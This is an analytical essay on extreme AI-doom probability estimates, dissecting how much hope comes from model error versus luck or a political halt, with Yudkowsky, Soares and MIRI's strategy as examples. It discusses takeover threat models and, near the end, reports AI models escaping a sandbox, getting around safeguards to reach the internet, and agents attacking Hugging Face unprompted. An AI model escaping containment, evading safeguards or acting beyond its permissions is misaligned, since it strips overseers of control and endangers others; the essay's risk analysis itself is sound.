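# Whether the hope left in near-certain AI doom estimates is mostly the chance that the estimator is wrong

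## What a 95 to 99 percent estimate claims

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People often use the term more loosely, some to mean literal extinction and others to include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Elon Musk has put his at about 20 percent; Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent; and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, at 10 to 20 percent.

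A few people give much higher estimates. An extreme estimate is a p(doom) of 95 percent or more, and the remaining hope is the chance of survival it leaves, at most 5 percent. That hope could be the chance of a lucky escape that the person's own picture of AI allows, or it could be mostly the chance that the picture is wrong. If it is mostly the second, perhaps people who work on AI safety should plan for the worlds where the picture is wrong, since people survive mostly in those worlds.

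### Who gives such figures

The best-known extreme estimator is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In 2023 TIME reported his belief in "a 99% chance that AI wipes out all of humanity". In a September 2025 profile, reprinted in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times reporter recalled that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI was going to kill the reporter.

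Journalists reported both numbers. Yudkowsky's more recent writing under his own name gives no number. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write that "if any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" with techniques and understanding remotely like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). Superintelligence here means a system that outthinks humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky took the same position at a panel on 26 January 2026, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026).

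Soares avoids percentages too. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (16 October 2025), he said that "building it anytime soon would be a death sentence". He also complained that people mishear him as warning of a tiny risk that deserves attention anyway. He answered "I expect it to" when asked whether he goes about his days afraid that AI will kill him and everyone he loves.

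Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has given several percentages. The figure is 99.9 percent in the headline of a June 2026 interview, VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, and 99.99 percent in Axios in September 2026. The figure in an undated TweakTown article, *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*, is for a broader event that includes AI enslaving humanity.

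Survey medians are far lower. The campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* lists medians of 5 to 10 percent for machine-learning researchers in 2023, depending on the question's wording. Even among 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, a group selected for concern about the subject, the median was 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, and the highest answer was 95 percent.

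### Odds and log odds

Percentages close to 100 are hard to compare by eye. Raising p(doom) from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the chance of survival by a factor of ten, and odds make this easier to see. A p(doom) of 97 percent leaves a 3 percent chance of survival, which is odds of 3 to 97. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2 they are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds. Even odds are 0 bits, and odds of 3 to 97 are about −5 bits.

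On the log-odds scale, going from 1 to 2 percent is about as large a step as going from 33 to 50 percent, roughly one bit. Someone who cares only about how much the odds have moved should find the two steps equally impressive, although the second adds 17 percentage points to the chance of survival and the first adds 1.

| p(doom) | Odds of survival | Log odds (bits) | Where the figure comes from |
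|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 to 19 | −4.2 | lower limit of an extreme estimate |
| 97% | 3 to 97 | −5.0 | the example above |
| 99% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | Yudkowsky, in TIME |
| 99.5% | 1 to 199 | −7.6 | Yudkowsky, in DT Next |
| 99.9% | 1 to 999 | −10.0 | Yampolskiy, in VladTV |
| 99.99% | 1 to 9,999 | −13.3 | Yampolskiy, in Axios |
| 99.999999% | 1 to 99,999,999 | −26.6 | Yampolskiy, in TweakTown |

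Yampolskiy's lowest and highest figures are almost 17 bits apart, a wider gap than the one between his lowest figure and a coin toss. The extra nines seem much more likely to be emphasis than measurement, because measurements that far apart would mean he had changed his mind enormously at some point.

Hinton says that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", and Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of quoting them. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he complains that just after he got people to stop trading made-up dates for the arrival of AI, they invented p(doom) to trade instead. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The second digit of any of these numbers is therefore unreliable. The claim that survival is very unlikely is firmer, and readers can at least examine its assumptions.

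### If somebody builds it, or whatever happens

The sentence from the book begins with "if", so a reader can accept it and still think humanity will probably survive, because governments might keep anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that superintelligence doesn't exist yet and "its creation can still be prevented", in a remark quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas. They propose a worldwide halt to its development.

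A conditional estimate takes for granted that somebody builds superhuman AI. An unconditional one doesn't, and (leaving aside disasters from weaker AI) it is the product of two numbers:

P(doom) = P(somebody builds it) × P(doom if somebody builds it)

Someone who puts 99 percent on the second factor and 70 percent on the first has an unconditional p(doom) of about 69 percent, which is far from extreme. An unconditional 97 percent requires at least 97 percent on each factor, so it is also a very confident forecast about companies and governments.

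Justin Helps, a science educator who runs the YouTube channel Primer, gave very different estimates of AI doom depending on the question. In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, Shapira asks him whether AI can kill us and, if it can, whether it will. Helps answered the second question with "more like 95% doom". His overall estimate was 70 percent by 2100 but only 5 percent by 2040. If those two steps are the whole calculation, he gives AI about a 74 percent chance of becoming able to kill everyone this century (0.70 divided by 0.95). Helps could look extreme or relaxed depending on which figure a journalist quoted.

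The book's condition also specifies techniques "remotely like" the current ones, which makes it narrower than "somebody builds superhuman AI". Soares told Clearer Thinking that he leans towards thinking the field needs another technological insight before AI becomes superhuman. Nobody knows how closely the resulting methods would resemble today's, so the book's condition might not cover them.

Most public estimates come without any of these details. The 99 and 99.5 percent estimates attributed to Yudkowsky are worded as unconditional, but his written claim is conditional, so the estimates may well be conditional too. Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent has circulated both as the chance of extinction after superintelligence is created and simply as his p(doom). PauseAI warns that people often leave out the time horizon as well. Soares's "I expect it to" is clearly unconditional, but "expect" is compatible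 with a probability of 60 percent.

### The picture behind the figures

The estimator's model is the set of beliefs about AI, alignment and institutions from which the estimate follows. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares's model runs roughly as follows. Engineers make a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in new circumstances. As Kraus summarises the argument, training for success produces systems that pursue goals, but these are whatever goals happened to work during training. Soares compares this to the human appetite. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but once people had the technology, they used it to make Oreos. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of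 how a far more capable system will behave. Since nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, such a system would take over the resources that people need to live, and it would be too capable for anyone to stop. Engineers usually overcome their ignorance by trial and error, but the first attempt at aligning a system that could kill everyone must succeed, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. One careful developer wouldn't help much, because competitors would soon follow, and Soares thinks the race would go on if any single laboratory shut down.

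The course of events that this model predicts is its mainline: somebody builds superhuman AI and everyone dies.

The pessimists' estimate doesn't depend on everything they believe about AI. Soares says that runaway self-improvement, in which an AI keeps building better versions of itself, is "not central at all" to his thesis. He also thinks it less likely than Yudkowsky does that today's kind of language model can reach superintelligence. One of them must be misjudging that, but their conclusion is the same whichever of them is right. A model error means that at least one belief the estimate does depend on is false. Kraus, reviewing the book, names three places to look for one: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens in the years before anyone builds such a system.

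### Surprises and violations

A model-failure world is a possible world in which the estimator's model is wrong, whether or not people survive there. Suppose alignment turns out to be easy and AI systems do exactly what their users ask. The pessimists would have been wrong about something central, but a catastrophe could still happen. Axios lists two broad paths to catastrophe, and one of them is people turning extremely powerful AI into a weapon, which they could do with an obedient system.

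A positive model violation is an error that makes survival more likely. Kraus offers a possible example when he doubts that there will be a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could kill everyone. Without such a break, methods that worked on each generation might keep working on the next, and the need to succeed at the first attempt would be much weaker.

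Yudkowsky also calls a positive model violation a "miracle", which can mislead readers in two ways. They may think he means that the probability is negligible, which he did not intend. They may also confuse two kinds of luck, an unlikely outcome that their model allows and an outcome that shows their model is wrong. An example from an online forum where his readers discussed the word illustrates the difference. Someone who wins a million dollars with a lottery ticket is surprised, but someone who wins it without buying a ticket learns that lotteries don't work the way they thought.

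The first kind of luck doesn't require the estimator to be wrong. In the forum's AI version, many researchers independently decide to drop what they are doing and work on safety. That would astonish a pessimist, but it wouldn't refute any theory of how machines think. An example of the second kind would be AI systems turning out to be naturally corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them. MIRI's researchers spent years looking for even a toy mathematical model of an AI that would accept correction, and Soares reports that they kept finding holes in the proposals. If real systems had this property without anyone designing it in, the pessimist would have been wrong about how AI works.

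The distinction between an unlikely success that the model allows and an error in the model isn't always this sharp. When pressed for a way superhuman AI could go well, Soares imagined a "miracle team" that had worked in private and figured out how intelligence works. He also says that nothing in principle prevents people from making an AI that does good things, so the secret team's success would be consistent with his model, however unlikely it is.

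### Taking the model as true, or allowing for error

An inside-model estimate is the probability that follows if the estimator's model is true, while an all-things-considered estimate also allows for the chance that the model is wrong. Hinton may hold both. According to Soares, Hinton has said in an interview that his own number is nearer 50 percent and that he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues whose numbers are very different. If so, the 10 to 20 percent he gives in public already accounts for other people's disagreement. People who give extreme estimates rarely say whether they have made such an adjustment.

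A formula connects the two:

P(survive) = (1 − e)·s_in + e·s_out

Here e is the chance of model error, s_in is the chance of survival if the model is right, and s_out is the chance of survival if it is wrong. If the estimate is conditional, all three must be conditional in the same way. s_out is an average over every kind of error, including those that save nobody. Survival by an unlikely route that the model includes counts toward s_in, while survival that happens only because the model is wrong counts toward e·s_out.

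If s_in is 1 percent, e is 10 percent and s_out is 21 percent, the first term is 0.9 percent and the second is 2.1 percent, for a total of 3 percent. A person with these beliefs could truthfully report a p(doom) of 99 percent from inside the model and 97 percent all things considered. These inputs are only illustrative, and how the remaining hope divides between the two terms is in dispute.

Whatever the inputs, e·s_out can't exceed the remaining hope, because the first term can't be negative. At an all-things-considered 97 percent, someone who gives survival a 50 percent chance if the model is wrong can put e, the chance that it is wrong, at no more than 6 percent. If they put survival at 10 percent instead, e can be as high as 30 percent. So anyone who holds an extreme estimate after allowing for error must either be very sure of the model or believe that most errors wouldn't save us. With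 Yampolskiy's eight nines, the chance of being wrong and surviving as a result could be at most one in a hundred million. It's hard to see what argument about a technology nobody has built could support that, though the figure is less absurd as an inside-model estimate.

Accepting the pessimists' arguments also doesn't commit anyone to their percentage. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira says a podcast host invited him in 2026 to probe "the worldview of a Yudkowskian", yet his own figure is 50 percent. He may put more weight than Yudkowsky does on model error, or on the chance that nobody builds the AI those arguments warn about.

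For people deciding what to work on, leverage matters as well as the sizes of the two terms. Leverage is how much a given amount of effort, such as a year of one person's work, would raise the probability of survival in each kind of world (s_in and s_out).

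## The view that the remaining hope is mostly the chance of being wrong

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions from mostly anonymous participants in an online chat room. One asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could give them orders. He replied that he didn't know. He thought the situation was "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". He added that people could still hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model".

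On this view, the chance that the estimator's model of AI is wrong and people survive, e·s_out, is larger than the chance that the model is right and people survive anyway, (1 − e)·s_in. Yudkowsky attached no percentages to his remark, so we know where he was looking for hope but not how much he expected to find.

### What a miracle would have to change

Another participant asked whether the obstacle was mainly technical or social, and Yudkowsky said technical. He expected some company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and rivals to catch up or steal the code within three months to two years. To prevent a catastrophe, that company would have to use the time to align an AI powerful enough to stop everybody else. He thought this was too hard, and that even a company that kept its code secret and had the full two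 years would be "waiting on a miracle for alignment to be possible at all".

Yudkowsky used arithmetic to explain why good behaviour in training didn't reassure him. He imagined engineers training a young AI to expect 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then making it far more capable without retraining it. He expected the stronger system to work out that the answer is 4, because whatever makes it good at reasoning in general would override a local patch. He saw training a weak system not to manipulate people as the same sort of patch.

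If such patches lasted, that would be a positive model violation. One anonymous participant already expected something like it. They argued that a system needs deep fixes just to be useful on complex problems, and that designers would notice early, while the system was still weak, if it tended to manipulate them.

Steve Omohundro, who took part under his own name, hoped for a different violation. He thought today's neural networks were a temporary phase and expected developers to move to systems whose behaviour they could mathematically prove safe. Yudkowsky answered that this would require a major change in how people build AI. Even then, he said, a proof about the numbers inside a machine wouldn't establish what the machine was trying to do in the outside world. So he could be wrong about where the technology is heading and still think survival unlikely. He also expected that a real miracle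 would take time and a lot of unpublished work to exploit before it saved anybody. For him, s_out was clearly well below 100 percent.

Yudkowsky did leave a little room for luck. He thought the ideas of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, were wrong but at least foundational, and said that with ten more researchers like Christiano "something might go right". Yudkowsky's model allows for that kind of luck, so this small hope counts toward s_in.

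### Hoping to be confused

A commenter in an online discussion about hopes for AI alignment stated the view more directly. The essay under discussion expressed little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90. Its author defended this by saying that a collapse of civilisation would be unprecedented and that the future is hard to predict. The commenter objected that every path from here looks unprecedented. Even 2 percent annual growth for 400 years would make the economy nearly 3,000 times larger, so something strange has to happen fairly soon by historical standards.

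Someone else then offered what they considered a better argument. If the next century will be that strange, nobody's model of it deserves much trust, and a claim of near-certainty needs a watertight case. The commenter agreed that this was close to their own reason for not being nearly certain of doom. They wrote that in most of the worlds where people survive, they are deeply confused about things like what drives civilisation, how to reason well, and even whether AI doom matters. They found this uncertainty much harder to work with than the ordinary kind, and hard to plan around.

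This is almost exactly the claim that the remaining hope is mostly model error. But the commenter was explaining why they stopped short of near-certainty, so they may not hold an extreme estimate. They also had a much larger error in mind than Yudkowsky did. Someone who hopes that "some aspect" of a model is false can list the aspects and check each one, but it's much less clear where to start if the mistake might be in how you reason.

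Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a person who predicts doom would surely like to learn that their forecast was wrong but reasonable when they made it. It is less clear that they would like to learn it was unreasonable all along. A pessimist can only set aside some probability for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, but should already have lowered their estimate of doom for a mistake that critics can point to today. If people find the unforeseeable kind easier to contemplate, they will probably make e, the chance of model error, too small.

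### Two pessimists at 97 percent

Two people could both put p(doom) at 97 percent after allowing for error, and both give survival a 50 percent chance if their models are wrong. They could still disagree about where the remaining 3 percent comes from.

| | Hope mostly from error | Hope mostly from luck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is wrong (e) | 5% | 2% |
| Survival if it is wrong (s_out) | 50% | 50% |
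| Survival if it is right (s_in) | 0.53% | 2.04% |
| Survival through error | 2.5% | 1% |
| Survival with the model right | 0.5% | 2% |
| Total chance of survival | 3% | 3% |
| Share of the hope that error supplies | 83% | 33% |

The view is true of the person in the left-hand column but not of the one in the right-hand column. Their inputs differ by 3 percentage points in e and about 1.5 in s_in, and nobody can estimate either quantity that precisely. You therefore can't tell from someone's p(doom) of 97 percent whether their hope is mostly the chance of being wrong.

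It would be more useful to ask estimators to suppose that humanity is fine in 2100, and then to say whether their model was wrong or people just got lucky. The last row of the table gives the probability that the model was wrong, given that people survived. The commenter who expected to be deeply confused in most of the good worlds answered this question without giving an overall p(doom).

There is a general reason to expect the same answer from many extreme estimators. Error supplies more than half of the hope whenever

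e / (1 − e) > s_in / s_out

With the survival chances in the left-hand column, the ratio on the right is about 1 to 94, so any e above roughly 1 percent is enough. When people think their model allows almost no chance of survival, even slight doubts about the model can make up most of their hope. Yudkowsky's model in 2021 was close to hopeless, so on these numbers the view would fit him even if he had almost no doubt about his model.

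The argument depends on survival being fairly likely if the estimator is wrong, which is disputed. If s_out were 2 percent instead of 50, e would have to exceed 21 percent before the chance of error accounted for most of the hope.

### What 99 percent commits its holder to

At an all-things-considered p(doom) of 99 percent, the limit on e·s_out falls to 1 percent. If humanity would have even odds of surviving when the model is wrong, the chance that it is wrong can be at most 2 percent. Someone who admits a 20 percent chance of being wrong must think that people would survive in at most 5 percent of those cases. These limits assume that nobody survives if the model is right, and any chance of survival in that case would lower them.

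For someone whose hope is mostly the chance of being wrong, p(doom) depends largely on how much they trust their own reasoning. If s_out stays at 50 percent and s_in is negligible, an e of 10 percent gives a p(doom) of 95 percent, an e of 2 percent gives 99 percent, and an e of 1 percent gives 99.5 percent. Two people could agree about every fact of machine learning and still give estimates at opposite ends of that range because one of them trusts the argument a bit more.

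Being wrong at most one time in 50 is a demanding standard for a theory about machines that don't exist yet. Critics of very high estimates argue that more error should be expected, because the arguments for doom are long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts, and each step adds uncertainty. There may also be a selection effect, if people who worry about AI are better at discovering and passing on arguments for doom than arguments against it. An estimate calculated only from inside the model doesn't account for either problem.

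The usual defence is that a good enough model can rule out the alternatives. Another participant in the discussion of alignment hopes argued that someone might reasonably reach 99 percent this way. If that person couldn't convey the model, others would have a reason not to move far towards the estimate, but the failure would be little evidence of whether the estimate was right. The confidence could be justified even if nobody else could check it. This is coherent, but it gives an outsider little reason to adopt the same percentage.

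### Multiplying the steps

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and made a more direct challenge to its authors' confidence. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply that sets out the reviewer's calculation. The reviewer lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

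- Nobody ever builds superhuman AI agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70 percent).
- Better alignment methods work where ordinary training didn't (70 percent).
- An AI tries something terrible too early, and people shut it down and ban the technology (60 percent).
- AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

A catastrophe requires all five to fail, and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 is about 2.6 percent. The reviewer adds that even someone who gives each failure a 90 percent chance gets only 59 percent for the whole sequence. To reach 97 percent, the five steps must average about 99.4 percent each, and to reach 99 percent, they must average about 99.8 percent.

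Harms objects that this way of reasoning can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky named it the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years ago. People list many steps, give each a moderate probability and forget that an outcome can often come about by other routes. They also fail to update enough on the earlier steps. Harms shows that the same method can just as easily make doom look likely. Suppose that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and that 99 percent feels about right for any given year. Multiplying these gives a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone, a figure that comes entirely from dividing the century into years.

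The reviewer knew about the fallacy and believed that conditioning each step on the earlier failures avoided it. Harms thinks the reviewer committed it anyway. The third step, for instance, assumes that ordinary training has already failed to make AI safe, yet the reviewer's reasons for optimism there include directing the AI's drives through more reinforcement learning, which is much of the training that failed. The five steps also leave out catastrophes in which people misuse an obedient AI, a risk the reviewer puts at 8 percent, three times the headline figure.

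Updating on the earlier steps matters a great deal because one mistaken belief could affect all of the pessimist's answers. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the pessimist's model is right. If it is right, each of the five safeguards has a 99.9 percent chance of failing, and if it is wrong, each has a 50 percent chance. The first safeguard then has a 97.4 percent chance of failing. If it fails, that is evidence that the model is right, so the chance rises to 98.6 percent for the second safeguard and, if that fails too, to 99.3 percent for the third. The probability that all five fail is about 95 percent. Using 97.4 percent for every safeguard would give 88 percent.

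So a long list of steps doesn't rule out an extreme estimate. Somebody can be very confident about all five things if they are very confident about the one thing that connects them. The challenge then becomes a question about e, as it did with the bound on a 99 percent estimate. I think the reviewer's objection still holds up fairly well as a demand for justification, even though multiplying five moderate numbers is a poor way to make it.

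Harms also replies that the book never argues for a level of confidence. Its thesis is a claim about the world, which could be true even if readers should give it a probability of 40 percent. Harms even says that a non-expert who finishes this short book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error. Yudkowsky and Soares became that pessimistic through years of looking for solutions and finding none, and the reviewer knows almost nothing of that experience. He complains that the reviewer is at least as confident as the two authors, but in the opposite direction.

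The distinction is fair, but then nobody should cite the book as support for a 99 percent estimate. Any justification for the last few percentage points comes from the authors' experience. Years of failure by capable people are evidence that alignment is hard, but weaker evidence that it's impossible in the time available. Most of those people shared the same picture of the problem, and if that picture is wrong, they may have been looking in the wrong places.

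### Changing the allowance for error

One blogger has published the whole calculation twice, which makes it possible to see how much the allowance for error can matter. He started in June 2025 from a list of eleven claims that Shapira had drawn up, any one of which would undermine the case for doom. After giving each a probability, he arrived at an inside-model estimate of 30.63 percent. He thought this was too high and multiplied it by three discounts:

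- 0.75, because earlier predictions of the end of the world had all failed.
- 0.2, because superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, thought AI doom very unlikely.
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials didn't behave as if they were in danger.

The three together cut the estimate by a factor of eleven, to 2.76 percent. (He later restated the two figures as 37.5 and 3.38 percent.)

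He called these discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, and he had multiplied the probability. Applying the same discounts to the odds turns 30.63 percent into about 3.8 percent. This error is small compared with the guesswork in the discounts.

In 2026 he redid the estimate and got 17.42 percent. His inside-model estimate had barely moved, from the restated 37.5 percent to 42.22 percent. The change came mostly from the discounting. He dropped the discount for failed prophecies, partly because nobody would survive to record a correct prophecy of extinction. He also dropped the discount for insiders, whose earlier silence no longer reassured him and many of whom had since publicly warned of the danger. He still adjusted for the superforecasters' view, but now used a weighted average, with 60 percent of the weight on their median of 0.88 percent and 40 percent on his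 own figure. The old discounts would have reduced his new inside-model estimate to 3.8 percent.

Even the averaging method makes a large difference. He mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the same two estimates with the same weights in log-odds gives about 4.9 percent, less than a third of his published figure. He admits that the 60 percent weight is largely arbitrary. The superforecasters' median is for a different event, an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which excludes a loss of control that kills few people.

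His own figures are far from extreme, but the same arithmetic would lower an extreme estimate much more. Someone with an inside-model estimate of 99 percent who gave the superforecasters the same 60 percent weight would end up at about 40 percent. To stay at 97 percent, they could give the superforecasters only about 2 percent weight.

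## The view that the remaining hope is a decision to stop

Even if a pessimist is right about how dangerous superhuman AI would be, people could survive by deciding not to build it. This hope depends on enough people believing the argument for doom and acting on it, rather than on finding a flaw in it, so the useful work is mostly political.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, so it allows for the hope that people will decide not to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that, in Kraus's summary, would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

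MIRI (2025) described its strategy in the same way when it asked donors for $6 million in December 2025. From 2000 to about 2022 it had mainly done technical research on how to build such systems safely. It had since "pivoted to raising an alarm", and it described two teams to donors, one for communications and one for governance. The governance researchers had drafted an international agreement and were studying how to verify what people use AI chips for. MIRI still supported "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which included most of the governance work.

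### How much hope a halt can supply

One participant in an online discussion of AI risk put rough numbers on this hope. They thought doom more likely than safety but felt too unsure to say 99 percent, or even 90. Going through someone else's list of ways things might go well, they gave a 20 percent chance to researchers finding some simple value, perhaps honesty, that would work as a target for alignment, and about 20 percent to people agreeing not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for several years. Finding such a value accounted for only a third of their hope, since plenty could still go wrong afterwards, and coordination accounted for the rest. Coordination can't have added more than about 20 percentage points, so their total hope was at most about 30 percent.

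An extreme estimator can place much less hope in a halt. A halt doesn't affect an estimate that assumes somebody builds superhuman AI. Suppose a person puts that conditional estimate at 99 percent and gives a 2 percent chance that nobody ever builds it. Their unconditional p(doom) is about 97 percent, and about two thirds of the remaining hope comes from the halt. If they gave the halt a 5 percent chance instead, their p(doom) would be about 94 percent and no longer extreme.

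Someone this pessimistic about politics could still campaign for a treaty, since a 2 percent chance of saving everyone is worth a lot of work. But the campaign would make just as much sense if Yudkowsky's and Soares's unconditional estimates of doom were well below the numbers journalists quote.

A halt would also have to last until somebody solves alignment, or indefinitely if nobody does. The participant in the discussion wanted several years of restraint so that people could work out how to end the danger for good. When MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, it wanted an agreement to last until humanity understood these systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious people. Soares accepts that alignment is possible in principle, so a long enough halt could save people even if he is right about how AI works.

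### "What's that delay for?"

Yudkowsky had a very different view in September 2021. In the chat-room discussion, an anonymous participant asked whether it was hopeless to stir up so much public fear that every AI project became difficult. Yudkowsky asked whether the resulting delay would be three months or perhaps two years, and added, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?"

He also thought that fear might make it impossible to run a project that could use a breakthrough in alignment, if one came, and that officials might exploit the fear to argue that their own country had to build AGI first. He said he wasn't dismissing the whole strategy, but he couldn't see how it ended in victory.

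The participant replied that public opposition must have slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky took the same example as a warning, saying the opposition had ruled out the good uses along with the bad and driven the science into other countries.

Another participant suggested that if humanity couldn't agree to leave AGI alone, the obstacle was coordination. Yudkowsky said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, "but Earth was never going to go down that route". He considered the problem technical, given any level of coordination he found remotely plausible.

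Kraus recounts that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote, ostensibly as a joke, that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". MIRI changed its strategy the next year, and in its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* it said it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a draft treaty followed in September 2025. In four years, raising public alarm had gone from a plan Yudkowsky thought likely to backfire to his organisation's main activity.

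### A mistake about politics, or a new situation

The most charitable explanation is that MIRI reasonably changed its plans because the facts had changed. By 2023, it seemed more possible to MIRI that humanity would take on a huge project to end the danger. Public interest in AI had grown, and an open letter that year had called for a pause.

This only partly defends the 2021 forecast. Yudkowsky had ruled out a halt given any plausible level of *future* coordination, so his forecast already included a claim about how much people's attitudes could change. If a halt became realistic within two years, he had been too confident in ruling it out.

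But he may never have come to think a halt likely. If in 2021 he gave a technical solution a 3 percent chance and a halt 1 percent, and by 2023 the technical chance had fallen to 0.3 percent, a halt would have become the more likely of the two without any improvement in politics. Something like this probably happened, since a MIRI employee has said that the organisation's ambitious research push of 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing.

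The two proposals also differed. The participant in 2021 had asked about using fear to make AI projects harder, and Yudkowsky reasonably asked what a few months would achieve. A treaty with monitored chips and no fixed end date is a better answer to his question. The change therefore seems to combine fresh disappointment in technical work, a better political plan and some overconfidence about what governments would never do.

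The overconfidence matters most for people who planned around the outcome Yudkowsky thought most likely. Someone who believed in 2021 that coordination was hopeless had no reason to learn how chip monitoring works or to get to know any legislators. Yudkowsky himself wanted small, secret research groups that could exploit an alignment breakthrough, and such groups would be little help in negotiating a treaty. Political work also takes a long time. More than two years after its change of strategy, MIRI wrote that its governance team was "only just beginning" to move from high-level questions to specifics.

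Money was less of an obstacle than it might have been. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, a little over half its target, but together with other large donations, that roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

### The companies slow down

In the summer of 2026, some of the companies racing to build superhuman AI began to hold back. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The next day Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, although no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. He also mentioned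 the idea of "pacing the frontier", the name of a letter by AI company employees.

Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

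- Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, also endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to reassure someone who expects the disaster to start inside a laboratory.

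*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It also reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. Its CEO, Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

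UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that smaller-scale research continued. Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, about ten thousand times MIRI's planned budget for the year.

That kind of money makes critics suspicious of voluntary restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should police itself. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, found the agreement between rival labs unusual but noted that other forces still favoured acceleration.

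### Why slower progress isn't a halt

Amodei said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great and he believes that safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore partly about politics and partly about whether the conditional estimate is right.

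Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

On Yudkowsky's model, slower AI progress wouldn't let researchers learn to align dangerous systems by studying weaker ones, because those lessons stop being reliable once a system can kill everyone. Slower progress would mostly save people if alignment is easier than the pessimists believe, while a halt could save them even if the pessimists are right. A pessimist who hopes for a halt therefore has little reason to take comfort from slower progress alone.

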